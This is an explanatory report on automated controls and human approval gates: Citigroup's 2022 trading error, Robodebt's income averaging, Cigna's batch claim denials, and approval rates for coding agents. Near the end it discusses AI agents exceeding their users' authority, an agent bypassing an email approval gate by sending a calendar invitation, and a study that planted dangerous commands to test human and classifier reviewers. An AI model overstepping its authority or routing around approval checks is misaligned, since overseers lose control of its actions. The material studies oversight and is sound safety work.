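One of the soft blocks applied to baskets worth more than $100 million. It triggered, but PTE had no price for the index, so the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". "Wave notional" is the total value of a basket. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this warning.

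PTE's hard blocks still stopped any single order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second window then required final confirmation of the remaining 291 orders and displayed their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", although this figure was correct and was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell.

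Neither regulator explains why the trader accepted that figure, but there is some evidence that warnings had become routine. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk indicated that traders often received the limit pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. The firm's internal auditors had also reported that August that nobody monitored whether overrides of PTE's soft blocks were appropriate. (Habitual approval is also a problem for people who review insurance claims and the actions of coding agents.)

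### Fourteen minutes of selling

PTE sent the $196 billion to CitiSmart, a system that divides large orders into small ones and trades them. CitiSmart rejected seven orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. It began selling the other 284 with an algorithm that spreads an order over the day according to normal trading volume. This pace is one reason the firm sold only a small fraction of the shares.

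| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected by CitiSmart | 7 | $7bn |
| Began to execute | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163bn |
| Not suspended before cancellation | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

(The suspended and unsuspended orders come to $1.4 billion less than $189 billion. Rounding or the shares already sold may account for the gap.)

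Four controls in CitiSmart suspended orders during execution. One of them stopped trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. The firm had raised this percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that at 5% the control would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

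CitiSmart also issued 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The team that normally monitored them was on leave. The desk covering for that team didn't escalate the alerts. As prices fell, the desk's staff called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. A second monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

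The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07 while looking at a separate risk system. The system showed a short position of $800 million, which was growing quickly. It should have shown a long position of $1.075 billion from the client's trade, meaning the firm would gain if prices rose. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

An index of European shares outside the UK had by then fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's enforcement action was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the regulator.

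### What a basket limit would have caught

Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013. In 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The London desk had only the $100 million soft block. The erroneous basket was 111 times the New York limit, so the same limit in London would have cancelled all 349 orders before any reached CitiSmart. It would still have allowed the intended $58 million sale. London added the limit on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the event.

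The limit has to work when data are missing. The soft block triggered that morning even though PTE could not calculate the basket's total, and a hard block that triggered in the same way would have stopped the order. If the firm had programmed the hard block to ignore baskets without a total, the failed data feed could have disabled it, much as a missing argument can disable a Cedar forbid rule.

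A lower limit on individual orders would have been less effective. The firm later cut that limit from $2 billion to $250 million. Under the lower limit, the 291 orders that passed PTE could still have totalled as much as $72.75 billion. The true figure would probably have been lower, but this limit alone could not have guaranteed a remaining basket anywhere near $58 million. According to the FCA, a hard limit of 95% of average daily volume would have stopped every order. PTE applied such a limit only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart.

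Even the $4 billion limit would not block the same typing error on a smaller trade. If the trader had wanted to sell $500,000 of shares and typed 500,000 into "Quantity", PTE would have created a basket worth about $3.84 billion, more than 7,000 times too large. Because this was below the hard limit, only soft blocks could have caught it. Lowering the limit to $1 billion could have blocked a legitimate hedge, since the firm's full exposure from the client's trade that morning was over $1 billion.

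### Rule 15c3-5 and control of the limits

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made such checks mandatory in 2010 through Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It applies to brokers with access to US exchanges and similar trading systems. The UK regulators judged Citigroup's London firm under their own rules, which also require appropriate limits and controls against erroneous orders.

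The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out what the US rule requires. The broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that

- exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the broker itself;
- exceed appropriate limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates;
- fail a legal requirement that applies before an order enters the market, or involve a security that the person may not trade.

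Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

The rule sets no dollar amounts. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give the views of its staff, leave the amounts to the broker's reasonable business judgement, but the broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold and how it checks that the threshold is still suitable. Citigroup's 15% price control, unreviewed for two years, is the kind of setting this advice is meant to prevent. SEC staff also say that the controls must reject a bad order before it enters the market, so sending the order and quickly cancelling it is not enough.

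The required controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". If a hedge fund's trading program reaches its $5 million credit threshold, neither the fund nor its program may raise it. The broker may raise it during the day if circumstances justify it, and should document the reason. An exception lets a broker delegate some legal checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The broker can't delegate the financial limits in this way.

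This is a form of separation of duties, since whoever wants the trade can't also change the limit on it. Citigroup had trouble maintaining this separation. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade value in a system that quotes prices to clients, and 31 of the changes were increases. The traders didn't know that Citigroup's policy required a risk committee to approve these changes, and they made them without that approval.

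Firms can also disable controls by accident. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off some redundant checks in the software that routes orders to exchanges, and a bug disabled the check for duplicate orders as well. Nobody at the firm noticed for four months. In May, the software generated 1,066,493 orders in a single share, at about 600 per second, before staff stopped it. The exchange detected the problem first, because the disabled check could not issue alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the firm for testing each system's controls separately and never following an order through all the systems.

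### An order of ordinary size

Now suppose the trader had typed 58 million into the correct field but had misread the client's request to buy futures as a request to sell them. After selling futures to the client, the firm loses money if prices rise, so it should hedge by buying shares. The trader instead sells $58 million of shares, which doubles the risk on that part of the trade. If European shares rise by 1%, the firm loses $580,000 on the futures and another $580,000 on the shares.

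The table applies PTE's limits, and the basket limit London added later, to this sale and the two from the real case.

| Limit | Intended sale, $58m | Same sale, request misread | Actual basket, $444bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket over $100m (soft) | Pass | Pass | Warning |
| Single order over $50m (soft) | Pass | Pass | Warnings |
| Single order over $2bn or 200m shares (hard) | Pass | Pass | 58 orders stopped |
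| Basket over $4bn (hard, added later) | Pass | Pass | All orders stopped |

The first two columns are the same because both sales contain the same shares in the same amounts. An average order in either sale would be worth about $166,000, far too little to trigger even a soft block. The limits protect the firm against orders of the wrong size, but the mistake in the second sale is about what the client wanted. A check would have to compare the sale with the client's request to detect it.

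The risk system that alerted the trader on 2 May made this kind of comparison by combining the share sales with the client's trade, which a junior colleague was responsible for booking. In the invented case, if the colleague had read the request correctly, the system would show the firm's risk rising when it should be falling. If the colleague had copied the trader's version, the position would look properly hedged. The comparison is useful only if the second record is independent, as with the warehouse clerk's receipt for the shelving.

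Something similar happened at Citigroup in May 2018, although with a large order. A client wanted to transfer 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank. Citigroup planned to buy and sell that number at the same closing price so the trades would offset each other. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff on Citigroup's electronic execution desk saw only the rejected purchase. They didn't know it was half of a pair, so they split it into two smaller orders and submitted those to the exchange.

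The first order, to buy 2 million shares with no limit on price, was within the trading limit, and the exchange accepted it. The second, a sale meant to offset the purchase, was rejected and missed the closing auction. Nobody saw the rejection until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

The exchange's limit worked as designed, but it could not show that the reason for the purchase depended on a matching sale. Other numerical checks might still have helped. Two million shares was about 85% of the company's average daily volume, well above the 30% at which PTE's soft block triggered in 2022, and a price limit could have reduced the loss. In its review, Citigroup also identified a need for PTE to recognise offsetting trades and match them internally. That would use the missing information directly. (In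 Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the rule itself had a false premise.)

### FINRA's statements on AI agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has begun to address AI agents. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a new section on trends in generative AI, separate from its section on the Market Access Rule. According to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA warns that agents may act without human validation or exceed the authority the user gave or intended. For generative AI in general, FINRA discusses logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used, and having people review results.

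In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, lists "trade execution agents" among the types of agent that brokerage firms are beginning to explore. These analyse markets, generate strategies and carry out trades, with varying degrees of human oversight. He gives no figures for how many firms use them or how much they trade.

Ruppert's post states that FINRA's rules are intended to be technology neutral and that they and the securities laws still apply when firms use generative AI. It creates no new requirements. SEC staff had already said in 2014 that Rule 15c3-5 covers every order, whether a trader types it or a computer generates it. An agent that sends orders to a US exchange through a broker should therefore face the same kinds of limit as a human trader. The protection these limits give depends on how the broker sets them, and FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance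 Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA found firms with unreasonable credit and capital thresholds.

These limits can deal with part of the risk that an agent exceeds its authority. If a client authorises purchases of up to $1 million, a hard block can refuse an order for $2 million. But it would allow a $900,000 order for shares in the wrong company, unless the broker also had a list of the companies the client wanted. Ruppert also warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace, which would make it harder to find out afterwards why the agent chose that company.

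Firms need to decide separately how soft blocks apply to agents. If an agent had entered the Citigroup basket and had permission to choose "Override soft warnings", the warnings would have protected the firm only if the model interpreted them correctly. A broker could avoid relying on the model's interpretation by treating every soft block as a hard block for agents, or by sending the warning to a person. Sending it to a person would still allow unusual but legitimate orders, though someone who receives 711 warnings in one window may override them, as the trader did.

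## Australia's Robodebt and a rule applied as written

A rules engine can apply a rule that is itself wrong. Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments that it believed it had overpaid. The system calculated debts for hundreds of thousands of people using an often false assumption about their earnings, and the department had no legal basis for relying on that assumption.

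Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning. Software matched records and did arithmetic under fixed rules that people had written. The fullest account is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

### A year's income divided by 26

People on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on what they earned. The tax office has the total that an employer paid someone over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the result was more than a person could earn before losing benefit, the system inferred an overpayment.

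In an invented example, Kim earns $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and spends the rest of the financial year on benefit. The benefit pays $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. Kim correctly reports no earnings for her 13 fortnights on benefit and receives $550 each time.

Kim's employer tells the tax office that it paid her $13,000 that year. The system averages this over 26 fortnights, which gives $500 each. Someone earning $500 a fortnight would be due only $350 in benefit, so the system calculates that Kim was overpaid by $200 in each of 13 fortnights. It raises a debt of $2,600 and adds a 10% penalty, so Kim receives a demand for $2,860 when she owes nothing.

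Two other people, Lee and Sam, are also on benefit in the same months, report no earnings, and have $13,000 on record for the year. Lee had a steady part-time job all year and concealed it. Sam earned all $13,000 while on benefit.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight off benefit | Actual earnings per fortnight on benefit | True overpayment | Debt from averaging, before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
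| Kim | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,600 |
| Lee | $500 | $500 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Sam | $0 | $1,000 | $5,850 | $2,600 |

The system has the same inputs for all three, so it calculates the same debt. That figure is right only for Lee, whose earnings really were constant, and is less than half of what Sam owes.

If Kim's employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, averaging over those months would have produced no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

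### From data match to recovery

For years, the department had matched its records against tax data to choose files for officers to investigate. Robodebt instead used the results to raise debts.

| Step | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years |
| First contact | An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient | A letter told the recipient to explain the difference online |
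| Finding out fortnightly pay | The officer required details from the employer if necessary | The recipient had to supply them |
| No better evidence | Averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic averaging |

Once the department had raised a debt, it deducted money from the person's benefits or, if they no longer received any, arranged repayments with them. If former recipients didn't respond, it could take their tax refunds or send debt collectors.

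Ending officers' inquiries to employers probably mattered more than automating the arithmetic. In 2015 the department ran a pilot and a manual version in which staff handled the cases, and these also raised debts from tax data when a recipient didn't reply. Dividing $13,000 by 26 gives $500 whether a clerk or a computer does it. In the earlier reviews, an officer could have obtained Kim's actual pay dates from her employer, which would have shown that she owed nothing.

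The full online system started in September 2016, before anyone had properly evaluated the pilot or the manual version. The department went from about 1,000 recipients in the last part of a limited release to 20,000 letters a week. According to the Royal Commission, 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017.

### Who had to disprove the debt

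Robodebt reversed the principle of fail-safe defaults, since the system raised a debt when it lacked information about someone's fortnightly earnings.

A person's failure to reply was weak evidence that they owed money. The department wrote to the postal addresses and online accounts it had on file, but some of the supposed debts were five years old, and former recipients had moved or stopped checking their accounts. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected to average the earnings of most people in the scheme.

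Replying didn't always help. The letter asked recipients to confirm their employer and their earnings for the period. Kim would have seen the correct figure, $13,000, and might well have confirmed it. Nobody warned recipients that the system would then average the confirmed figure across the year.

Kim would have needed old payslips to disprove the debt. The department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients didn't want a former boss to learn that they had been on welfare. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so even someone with all her payslips couldn't tell what she had to refute.

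The 10% penalty needed further proof, because it applied to people who had failed to report a change in income. Internal legal advice later assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change, so the average, which could not prove the debt, also served as the evidence of misconduct.

### The legal fault

Under the Social Security Act 1991, entitlement depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The department's lawyers and critics disagreed for years about whether an average could stand in for it. The Federal Court's most precise answer came from the judge who approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme, Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. He declared that a debt decision was invalid if the government

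- assumed that someone had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported,
- derived this assumption by averaging tax data over a longer period, and
- had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly wage, or other evidence to support the assumption.

The government's fault was relying on the average alone. The declaration doesn't forbid averaging altogether. If Lee's employer had confirmed that his pay was the same every fortnight, $500 would have been a well-supported figure.

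Robodebt's rule had a factual premise, that people earn evenly, and a legal premise, that the department could treat an average as proof. Changing the law could have fixed only the legal premise. If Parliament had redefined fortnightly income as annual income divided by 26, Kim's debt might have been lawful, but she would still have earned nothing in March. The Royal Commission objected to averaging on this ground too, because income support is meant to help people in the fortnights when they need it.

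### Tests of the code and tests of the rule

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification suits its purpose. A verification test for Robodebt might enter $13,000 and 26 fortnights and check that the system returns $500. The system would pass this test, and would pass it with a million other salaries, while still sending Kim a demand for $2,860 every time.

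Verification would still have been useful, because the online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to recognise two versions of an employer's name as the same. Tests against a specification could have caught such faults, along with some errors made in translating policy into code, but fixing all the software faults would not have changed Kim's debt.

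Comparing the averages with payslips would have exposed the false premise. The department's officers had been investigating about 20,000 files a year, sometimes with pay details from employers. Before sending any letters, staff could have run the averaging rule on those files and compared each result with the debt the officer had found. This would have taken little effort, though it would probably have understated the error rate among ordinary recipients, because the officers had chosen files where overpayment was likely.

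Once the scheme was running, the department could have checked how often averaging was wrong by drawing a random sample of debts and asking employers for pay records. The sample would have had to include people who never replied. Some of them didn't know they had a debt until a collector called, so the department couldn't have relied on complaints to measure how often averaging was wrong for this group.

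Legal review detected the fault before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy advice given at the same time warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would need to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March left out averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the policy department while that proposal was being prepared.

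In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the business rules and concluded that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements" and that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. The first conclusion was wrong. The second is close to a verification result, because it takes the information as given. The Ombudsman had seen the 2014 advice, but officials told him that the department had since changed the process to deal with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another official had intentionally misled him. It cleared the four other people it investigated, and concluded that there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove offences by the two officials beyond reasonable doubt.

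Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed welfare decisions, set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The Department of Human Services recalculated those debts from other evidence as the tribunal directed, but it did not appeal or stop averaging. It treated each decision as a correction to one person's debt, though the reasoning applied to every debt with the same basis. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily use them.

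The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to audit such systems, and wanted the welfare agencies to document the assumptions behind new compliance measures. Publication would have worked well for Robodebt, because anyone can check its central rule by hand, but it may work less well for machine learning. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission warned that more sophisticated AI could have even worse effects, partly because its failures would be harder to trace.

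### The government's defence

Ministers presented the scheme as recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it, and some recipients had been overpaid. The Royal Commission rejected as false the ministers' claim that the system had not really changed. Data matching with the tax office was an old practice, but before the scheme a match had led to an investigation.

The legal defence was that averaging was a last resort. An in-house lawyer at the policy department advised in 2017 that the government could act on averaged income if a recipient had not provided better information when given the chance. Officials later described the average as the best available evidence. The defence has some merit, because an agency can't wait indefinitely for people who ignore its letters, and a person who concealed earnings has a reason not to reply.

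The Commission answered that the 2017 advice cited no legislation or case law. A person's failure to reply does not make an average more accurate, and the department could still have asked employers for pay records, as its officers used to. The best evidence on file may be too weak to justify a debt, whoever is responsible for the gap. The system also applied averaging to people who confirmed their annual earnings, not only to those who failed to respond.

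Officials had also told the Ombudsman that new legislation was unnecessary because, after the 2014 advice, the department had added a chance to correct the tax data. The Commission found that this was untrue, since the plan had included that chance from the start, and that it made no sense as an answer to the legal problem.

In draft advice in August 2018, an outside law firm said that the department could not determine entitlement by averaging tax data. The government neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The department used other evidence to recalculate Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling on averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence that earnings were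 constant over matching periods. The government settled Amato's case with a court declaration against averaging, and announced on 19 November that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone.

### Refunds and compensation

According to Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. These totals count debts that had no valid basis, but not all of those debts were false. After recalculation from other evidence, some people in the class action turned out to owe at least as much as the government had taken from them. Nobody sampled the debts at the time, so the share that were false remains uncertain.

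The 2021 settlement added about $112 million. Murphy saw little evidence then that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder was more likely. The Royal Commission later made thousands of documents public, and the claimants used them to allege misfeasance in public office. That claim requires that an official knew of the illegality or was recklessly indifferent to it.

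The government settled that claim before a trial. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The judge, Beach (2026), called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. About 125,000 people had registered to share the money, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

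Most people who repaid an averaged debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing can get $1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Claimants may instead ask for an individual assessment, which could pay much more but requires evidence. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, with individually assessed claims to follow from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that helped fund the litigation has appealed over its share.

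## Human approval in Cigna's claim denials and in coding agents

Robodebt raised debts without an officer looking at each file. Many institutions keep a person at an approval gate to catch what the rules miss. The best evidence on how well this works comes from the US health insurer Cigna, whose doctors signed denials in batches, and from coding agents, whose users answer permission prompts throughout the day. Cigna's software compared billing codes using fixed rules, not a language model.

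### How a gate holds an action

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the log of a company's email agent, in which someone asks the agent to write and send an email about an event. The approval gate's settings specify when to ask for approval (after the agent has written the email), whom to ask (the person who made the request) and through which channel. When the draft is ready, the software puts an item in that person's work queue and the agent waits. The person replies that the event date should be October 31, without approving or refusing the draft, and the agent writes a new one.

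Two of these settings limit what the gate can catch. A language model reads the progress records to decide whether it is time to ask for approval, so the agent might never ask if the model misreads them. The approver is also the person who made the request, so the gate can catch the agent's misunderstanding of a request but can't stop an improper one.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent products relied on some form of approval during a task. Most such products ask for approval of each command or call separately, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

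An approval gate on one tool can miss the same action taken through another tool. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a firm that requires approval before an agent emails an outsider. The agent instead adds the outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends the invitation. The paper proposes requiring approval for sending anything outside the firm, whichever tool the agent uses.

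CopilotKit's *Governed Action Approval UI*, a guide for software developers, recommends showing the reviewer the agent's proposed action, the reason for it, the policy decision that led to the request, and what will happen if the reviewer approves or rejects it. The policy decision comes from the policy engine, but the agent usually supplies the reason.

In the five-plane design, the log records the decision to escalate, the capability that triggered it, the proposed action and the person's response. An auditor can use it to confirm that somebody approved every email to an outsider, but cannot tell from it whether that person read the email first.

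### PxDx, Cigna's procedure-to-diagnosis list

At Cigna, a nurse normally screened doubtful claims and a medical director (a doctor employed by the insurer) reviewed them. Former executives told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test cost less than denying it.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", uses a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered each one necessary. After a patient has a test, the doctor's office sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. If the pair is on the list, the software pays the claim. If not, the claim goes to a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

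A 2014 proposal shows why the company wanted to avoid individual review. Cigna was then paying every claim for one nerve test, and officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than it could cost to have a nurse and a doctor examine the claim, so the saving depended on skipping that review.

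In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters had seen an internal spreadsheet listing how many cases each medical director had handled, in a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors said the numbers were denials, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about them. One director had denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

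The 1.2-second average may partly reflect how long it took to process a batch, rather than how long a doctor thought about each claim, because a former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 claims at a time in ten seconds. But 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each come to 100 hours, which is too little time to open that many patient files. For requests to approve treatment in advance, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes, 200 times as long, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation. Some medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.

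### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer statement, Cigna wrote that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match. The check happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care. Hospitals and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied test.

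The 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's, since 300,000 denials would be 6% of 5 million claims. It is weak evidence of the quality of review, because doctors have no part in the claims that the software pays. Cigna says that medical directors review the other 6%, but the former employees' accounts conflict with this. So does the account of Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, who told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx claims.

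Muney defended the system on other grounds, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that reviewing each one by hand would require many more doctors and raise the cost of insurance. His argument has some merit, since some of the tests on the list are unnecessary for most patients. But he was arguing that review isn't worth its cost, while the denial letters carried a doctor's signature and a medical conclusion, which implied that a doctor had reviewed the claim.

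Cigna also points out that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and be paid automatically. This fixes clerical errors quickly, but the outcome then depends on a code chosen by the party that wants to be paid. If the office enters a listed diagnosis that the patient doesn't have, the software pays the claim. The refund agent's reason code had the same weakness.

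### What the signature proved

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain in 2021. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". Van Terheyden appealed twice, so three doctors in all ruled on the test.

| Decision | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PxDx denial | Procedure and diagnosis codes | Not necessary |
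| Appeal to another Cigna doctor | Records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency | Not necessary |
| Outside reviewer | Medical record, including the test result and risk of fracture | Necessary |

The signature on the first denial was good evidence that a medical director with the authority to deny claims had released it. Together with the software's result, it also showed that the codes were not a listed pair. It was not evidence that a doctor had considered van Terheyden's pain, because nothing the director looked at mentioned it. A patient with no symptoms whose doctor's office billed the same two codes would have received the same letter.

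The appeal shows that more evidence is not enough if the reviewer judges it by a bad criterion. The second doctor cited van Terheyden's records but expected them to show an earlier deficiency, which usually takes a blood test to establish. Cigna paid after the outside reviewer's decision.

Estimating how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong would have taken a random sample, as with Robodebt. One reversed denial isn't enough, and neither are appeals, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial and those who do are probably not typical.

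### The lawsuit and California's SB 1120

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the claims of six of them in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Three of the six, including the lead plaintiff, had not been through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy, and Cigna had no such letters for these three. The patients had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed the three from the claims about PxDx. Cigna's records were enough to settle whether PxDx had been used, which is a much easier question than whether a doctor had reviewed anything.

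The judge let the other three continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and California's unfair competition law. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this promise. Drozd answered that the plan's plain language didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", Courthouse News reports. At that stage a judge assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so he ruled on what the plan requires, not on what Cigna's doctors did. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

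By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained in the case, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

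California already required that a licensed and competent physician make any denial on medical grounds. SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, adds duties for health plans and insurers that use AI, an algorithm or any other software tool to review medical necessity. That wording leaves insurers little room to argue that code matching is not covered. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make the decision and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Signing a denial without considering these would not comply, but an inspector could not tell from the signature alone whether the reviewer had considered them.

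### Approval rates for coding agents

Coding agents ask their users for approval far more often than most institutional systems do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

The approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve requests without reading them, though Anthropic suggests that many do. Judging that also requires knowing how many requests deserved refusal. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses nine of them and mistakenly refuses one harmless request approves 99%. A reviewer who refuses ten requests at random approves the same share but will probably approve all the dangerous ones.

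Data from OpenAI show that a reviewer can approve a high share of requests and still be reasonably good at detecting actions the user didn't want. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It approves about 99% of them, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. It also refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted.

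Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, because a plan describes the work in terms they care about. A plan is also more likely to contain something a user wants changed, and users may reject it to ask for a revision.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that the prompts annoy them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that pre-approve some commands, and most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. The 97% figure therefore excludes many requests that the least patient users would have seen.

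### A planted dangerous command

Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this in a purpose-built environment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through the session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

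Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Readers can calculate from the published totals how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
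| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

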